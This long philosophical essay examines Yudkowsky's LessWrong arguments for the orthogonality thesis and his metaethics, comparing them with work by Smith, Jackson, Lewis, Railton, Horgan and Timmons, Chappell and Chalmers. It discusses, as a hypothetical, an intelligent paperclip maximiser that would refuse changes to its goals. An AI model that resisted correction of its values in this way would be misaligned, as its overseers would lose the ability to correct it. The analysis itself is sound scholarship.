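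But the resulting dissenters look broken. The grey man sets the transistor to −3 volts whatever the merits of the argument. If a drug did this to a person, we would say that it had interfered with her reasoning, not that she had weighed the argument and rejected it. A moral realist can therefore accept Yudkowsky's conclusion and reply that nobody ever claimed to be able to persuade a mind that is sabotaged, insane or too dim to follow. Realists typically claim only that suitably equipped people who investigate properly can discover moral truths, much as they can discover mathematical ones. Korsgaard's 1986 point that an irrational mind's indifference is no evidence about what reason requires applies to the grey man almost word for word.

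A defender of the orthogonality thesis can grant all this. The dissenting mind has to be good at prediction and planning, but it doesn't have to be rational in every respect. A trapdoor for a single moral argument would probably leave those skills intact.

It probably wouldn't keep a machine making paperclips for long, though. An advanced mind could meet the same argument again the following week, or reach the same conclusion by another route. It could also find the trapdoor while inspecting its own hardware and seal it. The builder would need a grey man on every path by which moral considerations might affect what the machine does, and that much interference might also affect the rest of its thinking. The thesis would be more secure if a mind could ignore morality without such interference, and Yudkowsky described a mind like that at the start of July.

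### The ghost in the machine

Yudkowsky thought that people resist the grey man because they imagine a ghost in the machine. They think of programming a computer as giving instructions to a servant, who can hand them back if he finds them unreasonable. The servant's good sense did not come from the instructions, so a valid argument can persuade him even when they are bad. Yudkowsky replied that a computer contains no such servant: "The code is not given to the AI; the code is the AI." Programmers can build a machine that reviews its own code and even hands it back to them, but how it does the review also depends on how they built it.

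Yudkowsky found the same ghost in the idea that a view is justified only if it could persuade a mind that assumed nothing. He thought that removing every assumption from a mind would leave a rock, not the ideally open-minded philosopher that people who hold this idea expect.

This may well explain why some people expect a machine to be persuaded by moral arguments, but the view held by rationalists in moral philosophy doesn't depend on a ghost. In Smith's theory, a rational agent tends to bring her desires into line with her beliefs about what is desirable. That tendency could be as much a part of how she is built as anything else about her. Smith claimed that a mind without it is less than fully rational, and we can't settle whether he was right by learning how minds are built.

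### The people Yudkowsky was answering

The opponents Yudkowsky named held simpler views than Smith's. By his account, the science-fiction novelist John C. Wright interrupted the third book of a trilogy for tens of pages to set out a universal morality that must persuade any AI. Yudkowsky grouped Wright with Marc Geddes, as people who dream of commands that no sufficiently advanced mind can disobey. He also described a milder hope, held by people who do not claim to know the true morality but expect an AI to find it if its makers leave it free. Among these he named John K. Clark, Richard Hollerith (with a question mark) and "Eliezer1996", himself twelve years earlier.

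He was fairly gentle with the second group. He wrote that people who hope for this consider themselves too flawed to teach a machine, and that their motive is better than a wish for absolute command. He still thought that they misunderstood freedom and that their plan would not work.

Yudkowsky named no moral philosopher in the post. He mentioned "many philosophers" only once, when he described their objection that Bayesian reasoning, a method of revising probabilities in light of evidence, depends on arbitrary starting assumptions.

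The grey man refutes the view Yudkowsky attributed to Wright, that a morality must persuade any AI, because a single AI that it fails to persuade is a counterexample. The example does not refute Smith or Korsgaard, who made claims only about rational agents. Readers who take the post as a refutation of academic moral realism are applying it to views it was not written to address.

The general idea was also familiar to moral philosophers. Fifty years earlier, Foot's *Moral Arguments* (1958) had described as "currently accepted" the view that nobody has to accept the reasons offered for a moral judgement unless he happens to hold certain moral views. On this view, when two people lack that common ground, their argument breaks down and only their opposed attitudes and wills remain. Foot thought the view was mistaken. Yudkowsky extended it from people to all possible minds and supported it with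 a physical construction, which is the more original part.

In the comments, a reader who professed to be "a moral realist at heart" suggested giving an AI extensive knowledge of what humans think is right and wrong, and letting it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code would be running when the machine made that judgement, and where the code had come from. The reader replied that the code would ultimately trace back to a programmer's keystrokes, but not in a way anyone could follow, because otherwise the machine would not be smarter than a human.

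That reply explains why we might not recognise the code, but not why the code would lead the machine to moral truth. The reader could have made a better reply by pointing out that a machine that proves a new theorem is also running code that somebody wrote, and nobody concludes that there was no mathematical truth for it to find. In mathematics, however, we can say what the code does, since it can check each step of the proof against agreed rules. A realist would have to describe a comparable check for ethics.

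### The comparison with mathematics

In November 2013, Chris Hallquist, who also wrote for LessWrong, made the comparison with mathematics in reply to people who had read the post as an attack on moral objectivity. He had heard that someone had cited it as a decisive refutation of moral realism. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument applies to every subject. Some possible minds do not accept modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". Others expect a pattern to fail because it has always held, so telling them that this reasoning has never worked would only make them expect it to work next time.

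Hallquist also described minds that never learn, using an example of Yudkowsky's. Such a mind is sure that a monkey filled an urn with ten balls, choosing each one separately with a one-in-four chance of picking red. It draws three red balls in a row. Because it believes each ball was chosen separately, it still puts the probability that the next ball is red at one in four, and it would do so after any run of draws. Yet we don't doubt that there is a fact about what the urn contains. Hallquist concluded that the lack of an argument to persuade every mind gives us no more reason to doubt moral truth than to doubt the age of the earth.

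The 2008 post supports his reading. Yudkowsky opened it with "the sky is blue" and "murder is wrong" side by side. He also gave an example about drawing four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. Laplace's rule of succession adds one to the number of reds and two to the number of draws, giving a probability of 5/7 that the next ball is red. Yudkowsky observed that a mind with different initial beliefs about the barrel could follow the rules of probability just as strictly and arrive at 2/7. He inferred that objectivity cannot depend on being able to convince every physically possible mind, but not that there is no objectivity.

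Anyone who uses the post against moral realism must therefore be ready to use it against arithmetic. The comparison also shows that the post gives the orthogonality thesis little support. As some of Hallquist's commenters noticed, a "universally compelling" argument could be one that persuades every possible mind, or one that persuades every sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. No argument in any field persuades every possible mind, but many in mathematics and physics persuade all the sane and intelligent ones, or come close. A mind that rejected modus ponens and expected every regularity to fail could not run a steel mill or turn a planet into paperclips.

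Supporters of the motivating-belief objection think that moral arguments are like this too, so that any mind clever enough to be dangerous would accept them. To resist them, a defender of orthogonality has to show that ethics differs from physics in this respect. One obvious difference is that bad metallurgy will ruin a plan to make paperclips, whereas nobody has shown that bad ethics would. This is a stronger consideration than the number of possible minds, but it is a claim about what successful planning requires, and neither that number nor the grey man supports it.

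### The tortoise

A mind can also accept an argument without acting on it. The grey man's transistor registers only whether the mind agrees, and a paperclip maximiser might agree that killing is wrong and keep killing. Yudkowsky discussed the step from accepting an argument to acting on it in *Created Already In Motion*, posted on 1 July 2008.

He borrowed the set-up from a short dialogue of 1895, Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a conclusion from Euclid. The Tortoise already accepts two premises:

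- (A) If two things each equal a third, they also equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal some third thing.

The Tortoise does not yet accept the conclusion, (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and he can go on adding premises like this for ever.

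Yudkowsky argued that the Tortoise lacks a process, which he called a "dynamic". To reason, a mind that believes X and "if X then Y" must actually add Y to its beliefs. A rock has no such process, so it would never draw a conclusion, however many premises we wrote on it. He therefore held that a mind has to be "created already in motion", with such a process running from the start.

He then applied this to action, using an invented word, "fuzzle". Suppose a mind believes that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle, and that there is a toddler on the tracks. It will do nothing unless it also has a process that sends whatever it labels "fuzzle" to the part that controls action. Telling it that acting on such labels is itself fuzzle only gives it one more belief. Even if we prove to it that minds with this process are more fuzzle than minds without, it won't install the process unless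 it is already disposed to rewrite itself in whatever way it believes is more fuzzle.

This mind can reason perfectly well about what is fuzzle, but its builder never connected those conclusions to its behaviour. It does not need a grey man, and nobody has sabotaged it.

One reader objected that the regress starts again, because the mind would need a second dynamic telling it to run the first. A reply in the comments was that a dynamic is a process that runs, not an instruction, and Yudkowsky added a similar clarification to the post. That seems right, since a thermostat works without needing an instruction to follow its wiring.

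Another reader makes the more serious objection that Yudkowsky tells us only that the mind sends things labelled "fuzzle" to its action system, which is true of anything a mind decides to do, moral or not. If "fuzzle" just means "chosen", every agent has the process, and the example shows only that rocks don't act. If it means "morally right", Yudkowsky is assuming that a mind could sincerely judge something right without being moved to do it. Motivational internalists deny this, and would say that a mind without the process does not really have the concept of rightness. The invented word makes the example clear but hides this dispute, because nobody has any views about what it takes to understand a word that Yudkowsky made up.

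The argument doesn't prove the Humean theory of motivation either. The process is not a belief, but it isn't obviously a desire. Nagel could say that in some minds recognising a reason leads directly to action, just as in some minds believing A and B leads directly to believing Z. Yudkowsky's example does count against the claim that recognising a reason must have this effect in every mind, however it is built.

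### What philosophers had already done with the tortoise

Yudkowsky credited Carroll, and Douglas Hofstadter for a paraphrase, but no philosopher who had written about the dialogue since. His diagnosis was old. According to Engel (2004), in *Dummett, Achilles and the Tortoise*, Gilbert Ryle replied in the 1940s that grasping a rule of inference is a kind of practical knowledge, or knowing how, rather than knowledge of a further truth. Simchen (2023), in *Rules and Self-Citation*, calls "familiar" the distinction between accepting a rule as a guide to action and accepting it as a mere truth. That distinction is close to Yudkowsky's distinction between a dynamic and a belief.

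The dialogue is well known, but Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a collection of essays on it, that more than 120 years of discussion have produced no accepted solution.

Applying the dialogue to action was not new either. In 1995 the philosophy journal *Mind*, which had first published the dialogue, reprinted it in an issue that also contained two papers about practical reason. In "Practical Tortoise Raising", Simon Blackburn had Achilles and the Tortoise argue about the reasons that move people to act. The Tortoise takes the strongly Humean position that no reason of any kind moves anyone unless a passion is at work.

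Schueler (1995), in *Why "oughts" are not facts*, told a story that comes even closer to Yudkowsky's. The narrator is about to cross a busy street when old Mrs Ganderhoot, who has been standing in the rain, lists facts that seem to show he ought to help her across. He accepts them all, and agrees that he morally ought to help, that he has no non-moral reason not to, and that he therefore ought to help, all things considered. As soon as there is a gap in the traffic, he runs across without her.

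Schueler separated three questions that Achilles confuses: whether the premises support the conclusion, whether it would be reasonable for the Tortoise to accept the conclusion given everything else he knows, and whether he will in fact accept it. If the Tortoise had measured the sides of the triangle and found them unequal, he might do better to give up a premise than to accept the conclusion. And people sometimes fail to believe what they can see they have overwhelming reason to believe, for example when it would ruin a friend's reputation. Schueler thought the narrator shows the same kind of irrationality when he fails to act as he can see he ought to.

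Yudkowsky's post deals only with whether a mind *will* draw the conclusion or act on it. On that question he restated in the language of computing what Ryle, Blackburn and Schueler had already published, apparently without knowing their work. His one useful addition was the case of a designed machine. Schueler's narrator knows what he ought to do but doesn't do it, so we naturally look for something wrong with him. An engineer, however, can leave out the process that connects a machine's moral conclusions to its actions, and the machine is then working as she designed it.

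The parallel with logic may help the rationalist on the question of whether a mind *ought* to be moved. A Tortoise who accepts A, B and C but never Z is a bad reasoner. If a mind that lacks the moral process is just like him, it is a bad reasoner too, which is what rationalists have claimed all along. *Constructivism and particularism*, a chapter that also begins from the Tortoise, moves between reasoning about belief and reasoning about action as though there were no significant boundary between them.

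A defender of orthogonality has to insist on the boundary between drawing conclusions from beliefs and acting on moral conclusions, which *Constructivism and particularism* plays down. A machine must draw conclusions from its beliefs to plan anything, but it could plan very well without ever acting on its moral conclusions. This difference is the best support the tortoise argument gives the thesis, and Yudkowsky did not spell it out in the post.

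### From unmoved minds to paperclip maximisers

Taken together, the two posts make a good case that a mind could be excellent at prediction and planning, follow a moral argument to its end, and not be moved by it. An opponent can still say that such a mind would not truly understand the argument, or that it would turn out to lack some ability it needed. (Constitutivists, who hold that agency itself brings certain norms with it, would take the second course.)

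This existence claim is close to the orthogonality thesis but weaker. A mind that is indifferent to morality need not want paperclips, or anything else in particular, so a defender of the thesis also has to show that almost any goal could guide an intelligent agent.

Arbital argues for this by supposing that aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce, and how to find plans that produce a lot of them. These are ordinary factual questions that we would have no special difficulty with. An agent that wants paperclips could therefore ask the same questions and act on the answers without being paid. On the strong version of the thesis, this agent needs no peculiar blind spot, and wanting paperclips for their own sake makes it no less capable than someone who makes them for money.

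The aliens example improves on the 2008 posts because it explains why the choice of goal should make so little difference to intelligence. But it doesn't show that an agent would keep its goal after reflecting on it. People who make paperclips for money can think hard about what is worth wanting and still make paperclips for as long as they are paid. An agent that wanted only paperclips might conceivably think about the same question and stop. Yudkowsky recognised this, and wrote that the strong version of the thesis would be false if such an agent could keep its goal only by being unable to notice how pointless it was.

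He answered that an agent judges any proposed change to itself by its present goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, since he would expect more people to die if he took it, and a paperclip maximiser would refuse to become kind, since there would then be fewer paperclips. This is convincing about changes the agent chooses. But someone who thinks that moral knowledge motivates by itself would say that the machine starts to care because of what it learns, without choosing to become kind.

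The Arbital statement also separates the thesis from moral relativism more clearly than the 2008 posts do. Yudkowsky wrote that the thesis describes which minds could exist. It does not imply that all moralities are equally justified. A paperclip maximiser that takes a person apart for the atoms has worked out only that doing so will produce more paperclips. It has not considered what human life is worth. Watching it rewrite itself many times could teach us a great deal about making paperclips, but nothing about what is right. A moral realist can accept both the thesis and this account of the maximiser.

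The thesis does conflict with one view about morality, that by the definition of rightness, knowing what is right must motivate any being. Yudkowsky knew of no standard name for this view and called it "universalist moral internalism". It is nearly the same as the third premise of the motivating-belief objection. Someone who holds it might say that the paperclip maximiser is not really intelligent, or does not really understand rightness. Yudkowsky replied that if the machine can build Dyson spheres, structures that capture the whole output of a star, and can predict with great accuracy what people will say about right and wrong, then refusing to say that it is intelligent or understands rightness does not change what it can do. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that the machine will be harmless, but it does not refute the internalist's account of moral understanding.

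Later critics have tended to accept that such a mind is possible and argue about how much that matters. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* treats Bostrom's case as a reasonable answer to people who think an AI is guaranteed to behave morally, but argues that people move from it to a much stronger claim and so exaggerate the chance of a hostile AI. That criticism is fair for the 2008 arguments, because neither the grey man nor the missing process shows how likely anyone is to build such a mind.

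Yudkowsky's side of the argument has changed little. His *Orthogonality Thesis* on the AI Alignment Forum, which he and other editors last updated in February 2025, still opens with the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. Writers on LessWrong were still linking to *No Universally Compelling Arguments* in August 2025.

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* gives a realist's response and, like Hallquist, draws on mathematics, but to support the opposite conclusion. It argues that an AI that took over the world would have to know calculus, and would know that there cannot be a married bachelor. If it can discover such non-physical facts, it should be able to discover moral facts too. The post also warns that we cannot settle the matter just by imagining a brilliant paperclip maximiser. This is a respectable defence of the second premise of the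 motivating-belief objection, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know moral truths. It doesn't support the third premise, that knowing them would motivate the agent. Calculus is an awkward comparison for anyone defending that premise, because knowing calculus doesn't make anyone want to do anything.

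## Was Yudkowsky's account of "right" already in the philosophical literature?

Most of Yudkowsky's account was already in the philosophical literature. Although he denied that any moral argument would persuade every possible mind, he believed in moral truth. In the summer of 2008 he proposed that "right" names a fixed set of things that human beings value on reflection. On this theory, an alien with other goals is pursuing something else, not disagreeing with us about what is right. Philosophers had published closely related theories in the 1980s and 1990s, along with the most serious objection to his.

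### The pebble-sorters

In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a fable from August 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a species that cares above all about building heaps of the correct size. Its members cannot say what makes a heap correct. An early leader, Biko, declared a heap of 91 pebbles correct, and it took centuries for educated opinion to turn against him. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. Readers may work out before the pebble-sorters do that the correct sizes are the prime numbers. (91 is 7 times 13, and 1,957 is 19 times 103.)

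The pebble-sorters are about to build artificial intelligence, and most of them are not worried, although a superintelligence could know everything about prime numbers without having the goal of building prime heaps. Cleverer creatures have always built better heaps, so the pebble-sorters assume a superintelligence would immediately see that a heap of 8 is wrong. They think even a machine Biko had built to make heaps of 91 would eventually notice the mistake and rewrite its own goal.

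One reader commented that if the pebble-sorters programmed the machine to make "correct" heaps, it would quickly work out that they meant primes. The reader is probably right, but concedes Yudkowsky's point, because the pebble-sorters would have to give the machine that goal. In the story, Biko's machine has the goal of making heaps of 91.

The story also includes "Heap Relativists", who hold that opinions about heaps merely drift and that no heap is really incorrect. They are wrong, because Biko's heap was incorrect by the standard the pebble-sorters had been following all along, even though nobody could state it. Pebble-sorters can therefore make mistakes about heaps and correct them. Humans don't care about heaps, but they aren't mistaken about which ones are correct. Yudkowsky thought that morality is to us roughly what correctness is to the pebble-sorters.

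### What "right" stands for

Yudkowsky had set out the theory directly at the end of July, in *The Meaning of Right*. He began with a simple machine for saving children. It searches forward from its possible actions and marks every situation it could reach. It also searches backward from situations in which the child lives and marks everything that leads to them. Where the two sets of marks meet, the machine has a plan, which it carries out. For this machine, he suggested, "should" stands for "leads to the child living".

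For a human being, "should" stands for a far longer list of considerations, which everyone uses daily but nobody can write out in full. It includes whether people survive, are happy and control their own lives, whether justice has been done, and much else, along with any moral arguments that would change our minds if we heard them.

Yudkowsky compared rightness to the remainder a number leaves when divided by five. If people's brains worked this out automatically, a group of 17 objects would look "2-ish" to them. The objects have no physical "2" label, but it is still true that they are 2-ish and false that they are 3-ish, because there is a definite way to compute the answer. He thought moral claims are true or false in the same way.

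Yudkowsky treated "right" as a function of the act alone, with one particular set of values already built in. If I took a pill that made me want to kill people, it would change what I want and what I do, but it would not change the function, so killing would still be wrong. If "right" were instead a function of both a person and an act that applied the person's values to the act, the pill would make killing right for me.

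He used the same idea to answer G. E. Moore's open question argument. Moore had argued that whatever natural property we identify with goodness, we can still sensibly ask whether things that have it are good. Yudkowsky replied that the question seems open only because we can't read the function in our heads. If we could write it out in full and substitute it for the word "good", asking why happiness is good would be like asking why 4 equals 4.

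This lets Yudkowsky accept both moral truth and orthogonality. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser could learn what is right, just as a human can learn which heaps the pebble-sorters would call correct, but it would have no more reason to act on that knowledge than the human has to build those heaps. Brink's externalism had already allowed that someone could recognise a moral truth and be indifferent to it. Yudkowsky added that the machine is indifferent because a different computation controls what it does.

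### Chappell's reconstruction

Richard Chappell, a professional philosopher, objected within two weeks that the theory leaves no room for moral disagreement. Suppose Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. If Bob means only that Bob's norms prohibit abortion, Sally can hardly dispute it.

Yudkowsky replied, in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, that Bob can easily be wrong about what his own norms imply. He may have false beliefs about what a foetus is aware of, or his idea of a person may rest on confusions about consciousness. His religious upbringing may still influence him in a way he would reject if he noticed it. Sally could be right about any of these things. Since both are human, they probably also have very similar norms, in which case they are talking about the same thing and at least one of them is mistaken.

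This is a good answer to the objection as Chappell first put it. In a 2011 discussion on LessWrong, Chappell reconstructed the theory more clearly than Yudkowsky had. He interpreted "right" as a rigid designator, a term that picks out the same thing in every possible situation. Saul Kripke, the philosopher who introduced the idea, used the example of the metre. People once used a bar in Paris to settle how long a metre was. If someone had heated the bar, it would have become longer, but the length of a metre would not have changed, because "metre" names a certain length and not whatever length the bar happens to have.

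On Chappell's reading, a speaker's values play the part of the bar. "Right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are goods such as happiness and freedom. It has this meaning because X, Y and Z are what the speaker would value on suitable reflection. Murder would therefore still be wrong even if I had the desires of a serial killer. But a version of me with those desires would speak a slightly different language, in which "murder is right" was true, so we would be talking past each other.

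Chappell thought this account much better than the crude theory that "right" means "what I want", since nobody can make murder right by coming to want it. He still had three objections.

His main objection was that people can disagree fundamentally about morality. He imagined two people who differ about abortion even though they know all the facts and everything that follows from their own values. It seems they could share the concept of what there is reason to do but differ about what it applies to. On Yudkowsky's theory, they could not be disagreeing, just as two people are not disagreeing when one says "I am tall" and the other says "I am not tall".

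A sympathetic reader answered that because people don't fully know their own values, they can seem to disagree fundamentally when they don't. Chappell replied that this allows for more ordinary mistakes, but not for disagreement between people who have made none. Another reader accused him of begging the question by assuming that such people could still disagree. This is partly fair, because nobody has met anyone who knows everything that follows from their values. But Chappell's claim was about what "ought" means, and an imaginary case can be good evidence for that if competent speakers generally describe it as he does.

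Chappell also objected that the theory makes each speaker infallible about whether their most basic values are right. I may not know what those values are, but I can know from the meaning of "right" alone that they are right, whatever they turn out to be. Readers replied that people are often badly mistaken about their values, and Yudkowsky had written that there is no general principle of trusting one's moral intuitions. Neither point answers the objection, which is about our basic values, not our opinions about them. A more direct reply was that this infallible knowledge is trivial, because it amounts to knowing that one runs some computation or other.

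But the corresponding doubt does not seem trivial. Someone can seriously wonder whether human nature is bad at root, so that people who reflected for a million years would end up endorsing cruelty, and would be wrong. Chappell's objection succeeds here because Yudkowsky's answer to Moore doesn't account for this doubt. His answer explains why I might doubt whether X, Y and Z are right, since I can't recognise them as the contents of my own function. But I can doubt whether my basic values are right, *whatever they are*, without having to recognise any list.

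Finally, Chappell argued that if morality is objective, people's preferences should not help determine what "right" refers to. The reply was that only minds contain information about morality, and that different possible minds contain different information, so nothing could be as objective as he wanted. Chappell answered that this would be a reason to accept Mackie's error theory and say that nothing is right or wrong. Similarly, a child who finds out that her mother left the coin under the pillow learns that there is no tooth fairy, not that the tooth fairy is her mother.

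His opponent in the thread replied that people often keep using a word after such discoveries, and would still call a car a car even if it flew and had no wheels. Which comparison fits "right" depends on how many of our beliefs about rightness have to be true for the word to apply to anything. This matters for the theory of moral language but very little for orthogonality, because an error theorist and Yudkowsky would expect the same behaviour from a paperclip maximiser.

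### "Logic all the way down"

Yudkowsky tried again in December 2012, in *By Which It May Be Judged*. Three people find a pie that belongs to nobody. Zaire wants all of it. Yancy thinks each should get a third, and Xannon thinks a fair division would give everyone's ideas of fairness equal weight. Yudkowsky agreed with Yancy. He held that in a case this simple, "fair" just refers to equal division, and that Zaire can't change what is fair by using the word for something else.

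He then argued that no physical change could make it good to slaughter babies. Since we can't imagine a world in which it is good, he concluded that what is right is a matter of logic, not physics, like the fact that two times three is six. That fact is true even though nobody could find a six by grinding up the apples on a table.

This conclusion does not follow. If Kripke is right, water is also H₂O in every possible world, but that is not a truth of logic, and chemists had to discover it. Kripke could explain the necessity by saying that "water" is a rigid designator. A similar explanation could work for "right" without making morality a part of logic. Yudkowsky mentioned that "multiple philosophers" had compared his position to rigid designation, but said that he did not see it that way. He wrote that he was interested in fairness itself, not in the word.

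The comparison would have helped Yudkowsky answer his next critic, Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York. In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, Pigliucci (2013) agreed with him about the pie and the babies but rejected the claim that morality is logic "all the way down". He argued that logic needs axioms, and that neither logic nor physics implies that life is better than paperclips. He accused Yudkowsky of sneaking that assumption in. In Pigliucci's view, the assumption comes from the biology of conscious social animals, and moral reasoning then refines their evolved instincts.

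A commenter suggested that Yudkowsky and Pigliucci disagreed less than it seemed. Biology could explain why humans care about morality and not about some other logical entity, such as maximising paperclips. Pigliucci answered that Yudkowsky could not coherently say this, because he would then have to admit that biology is the right level for studying moral assumptions.

The commenter was right. Biology can explain how "right" came to refer to what it does, just as the bar in Paris explains how "metre" came to refer to a certain length, but it does not follow that biological facts make moral claims true. If they did, a different evolutionary history might have made it right to slaughter babies, and Pigliucci had just agreed that no change in the physical world could do so. Pigliucci was correct that logic does not favour the human function over the paperclip maximiser's. But a defender of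 orthogonality need not deny this, since the thesis implies that an intelligent agent could be guided by either.

### The theory's published relatives

The closest is moral functionalism, which the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson proposed in 1992 and developed with Philip Pettit in 1995. According to this theory, moral words get their meanings from their roles in folk morality, the body of everyday beliefs about right and wrong. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, divide these beliefs into three groups:

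- Input clauses connect non-moral descriptions with moral ones. An example is that killing is typically wrong.
- Internal role clauses connect moral terms with each other, as in the claim that doing what is best is always permissible.
- Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour. People who believe that they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

Suppose we write all of this as one long sentence, T(M₁, …, Mₙ), where the Ms are the moral terms. We then replace each moral term with a variable. If "right" was the i-th term, the definition is:

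*y* is right if and only if there are properties x₁, …, xₙ such that T(x₁, …, xₙ) is true and *y* has xᵢ.

To be right is to have whatever property plays the role of rightness in folk morality. The definition contains no moral words, so it is not circular. Folk morality contains contradictions and prejudices, so the relevant theory is "mature folk morality", the one people would converge on after removing them.

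According to both Jackson's theory and Yudkowsky's, moral claims can be true, their truth consists in facts we could in principle state without moral words, and people use moral words competently without being able to define them. Both theories also allow that a whole society could be wrong about slavery. They differ about whose standards count. Jackson and Pettit start from a public language and require any theory to explain how people come to share the meanings of moral words. Yudkowsky started from the computation in a single speaker's head and then argued that other people's are probably similar. Jackson's folk morality also includes beliefs about how moral judgement affects behaviour, whereas Yudkowsky's function consists of the things we value and the arguments that would move us.

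David Lewis gave another similar account in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989). He held, roughly, that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By valuing something he meant desiring to desire it, and the ideal condition was to imagine it as fully and vividly as possible. Like Yudkowsky, he made value depend on what we are like but not on our present opinions. However, his ideal condition involves imagination, whereas Yudkowsky's involves a survey of moral arguments, and Lewis more readily admitted what his theory gives up. He thought Mackie may be right that, strictly speaking, nothing meets all the conditions we place on values. He added that we can still loosely give the name to whatever comes closest, which is a reasonable way to settle the argument about the tooth fairy.

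Lewis also considered tying "value" rigidly to our actual dispositions, so that different dispositions would not have made different things valuable. He thought this makes the worry about contingency harder to express but does not remove it. Chappell made almost the same complaint in 2011, when he said that Yudkowsky's semantic tricks only moved the problem without solving it.

Ideal-advisor theories add the idea of consulting an improved version of oneself. In 1986, Peter Railton identified a person's good with what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's view, similarly extends our present decision-making with questions such as "What if I knew more?" But Railton was describing what is good for a particular person and used a different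 account for moral rightness, whereas Yudkowsky identified rightness itself with the result of the idealisation.

Michael Smith's 1994 theory is closer in that respect, since it concerns rightness. But Smith needed every possible rational agent to converge, whereas Yudkowsky hoped for convergence only among humans with normal brains. Yudkowsky's theory therefore avoids Lenman's Dalek objection, because the Daleks would be following a different function and would not count against the truth of our moral judgements.

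Neither *The Meaning of Right* nor *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* mentions Jackson, Lewis, Railton or Smith. Yudkowsky later acknowledged the resemblance to Jackson. In an interview he gave "moral functionalism" as one of the nearest search terms for his metaethics, and he used Jackson's phrase "mature folk morality" when describing what a very powerful AI should be programmed to do. He told a sceptical reader that he had invented the position himself when his work on AI required it, and had searched for the closest position in philosophy afterwards. In his December 2012 remark about rigid designation, he rejected a comparison that others had made.

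### Moral Twin Earth

Chappell's main objection was also in print before 2008, in Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons's "New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth" (1991). They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Putnam held that the planet's inhabitants refer to XYZ when they say "water", so if they say "water is XYZ" and we say "water is H₂O", we are not disagreeing.

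On Horgan and Timmons's version of the planet, people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to praise and blame each other and to decide what to do. But suppose that our use of these words tracks properties described by a theory about good consequences, while theirs tracks properties described by a theory about duties. Perhaps they feel guilt more readily than we do, and sympathy less. If "right" worked like "water", the two populations would be talking about different things and would have nothing to argue about. Horgan and Timmons thought this description was plainly wrong. We would say that the people on the other planet have different moral views from ours, and we might try to change their minds.

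Their immediate target was the realist Richard Boyd, who thought moral words refer to the properties that causally regulate their use. In 2009 they used the same argument against Jackson. R. M. Hare had used a simpler case in 1952, in which a missionary meets cannibals who apply their word for "good" to people who collect a lot of scalps.

Chappell's objection makes the same argument without a second planet. He imagines two fully informed people who use "ought" for the same purposes but apply it by different basic standards, and he expects us to agree that they are disagreeing. Yudkowsky accepted that his theory implies they are not. He wrote that if Bob and Sally's norms turned out to differ irreconcilably, they would both be wrong to believe that they had a disagreement. He said the same of a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser, which he called "just different optimization processes".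 But he advised against saying this of other humans, because we should presume that they share our norms.

He supported this by arguing that if we separated "should" from every particular standard, the two maximisers would have nothing left to disagree about. That is convincing for machines that only make paperclips and pencils, since they need not have any practice of moral argument. It is much less convincing for the people on Moral Twin Earth, who blame each other, feel guilty and, like us, use "right" to settle what to do. Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard base their theories on that use. They hold, roughly, that calling an act right expresses support for doing it, so two people who support incompatible acts disagree even if they agree about all the facts. Expressivism requires no mysterious moral properties and is compatible with a superintelligence supporting anything.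 Yudkowsky did not consider expressivism in his reply to Chappell.

Yudkowsky answered the charge that, on his account, Bob cannot be wrong about morality, but he did not answer Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth objection. On fundamental disagreement, he restated a position already in print. Lewis had allowed that if people's dispositions differ deeply enough, what counts as a value may differ with them. Horgan and Timmons thought a consequence of this sort refuted a theory, and Yudkowsky gave them little reason to change their minds.

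The objection counts against Yudkowsky's account of moral language but not against the orthogonality thesis. In the 2011 discussion, Chappell said it was obviously false that all agents would eventually converge on our values. One participant described a machine that wants to write the first thousand Fibonacci numbers on the Moon in mile-high digits, leaving out the 137th, and that ignores anyone who tells it the omission is arbitrary. Chappell did not deny that such a machine could exist. He insisted only that we can criticise its desires as irrational, where "irrational" means more than being bad at getting what one wants.

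## Did other early writers on AI use the philosophical literature?

Some did. Of these early writers, the philosopher David Chalmers best handled the question of whether greater intelligence would bring better values, but his 2010 discussion of it named only two philosophers, Hume and Kant. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote for LessWrong and worked at the same institute as Yudkowsky, cited many moral philosophers in 2011 and 2012 but hardly used them on that question. He also argued publicly with Yudkowsky about whether academic philosophy was worth reading.

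### Chalmers on Hume and Kant

Chalmers's "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, is mainly about an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which design still more intelligent ones. Partway through, Chalmers acknowledges that he has largely assumed that intelligence and values are independent, and he considers what would follow if they are not.

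Chalmers described Hume as holding that a system can have any values, however intelligent and rational it is, and Kant as holding that some values are more rational than others. If Kant was right, and if more intelligent systems tend to be more rational, intelligence limits what a system will value. A very intelligent machine might reject the values its designers gave it because they are irrational. This would make later machines harder to control, but it might also give them better values. Kant also thought that a fully rational being would be fully moral. In that case, Chalmers wrote, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting machines would presumably be benign.

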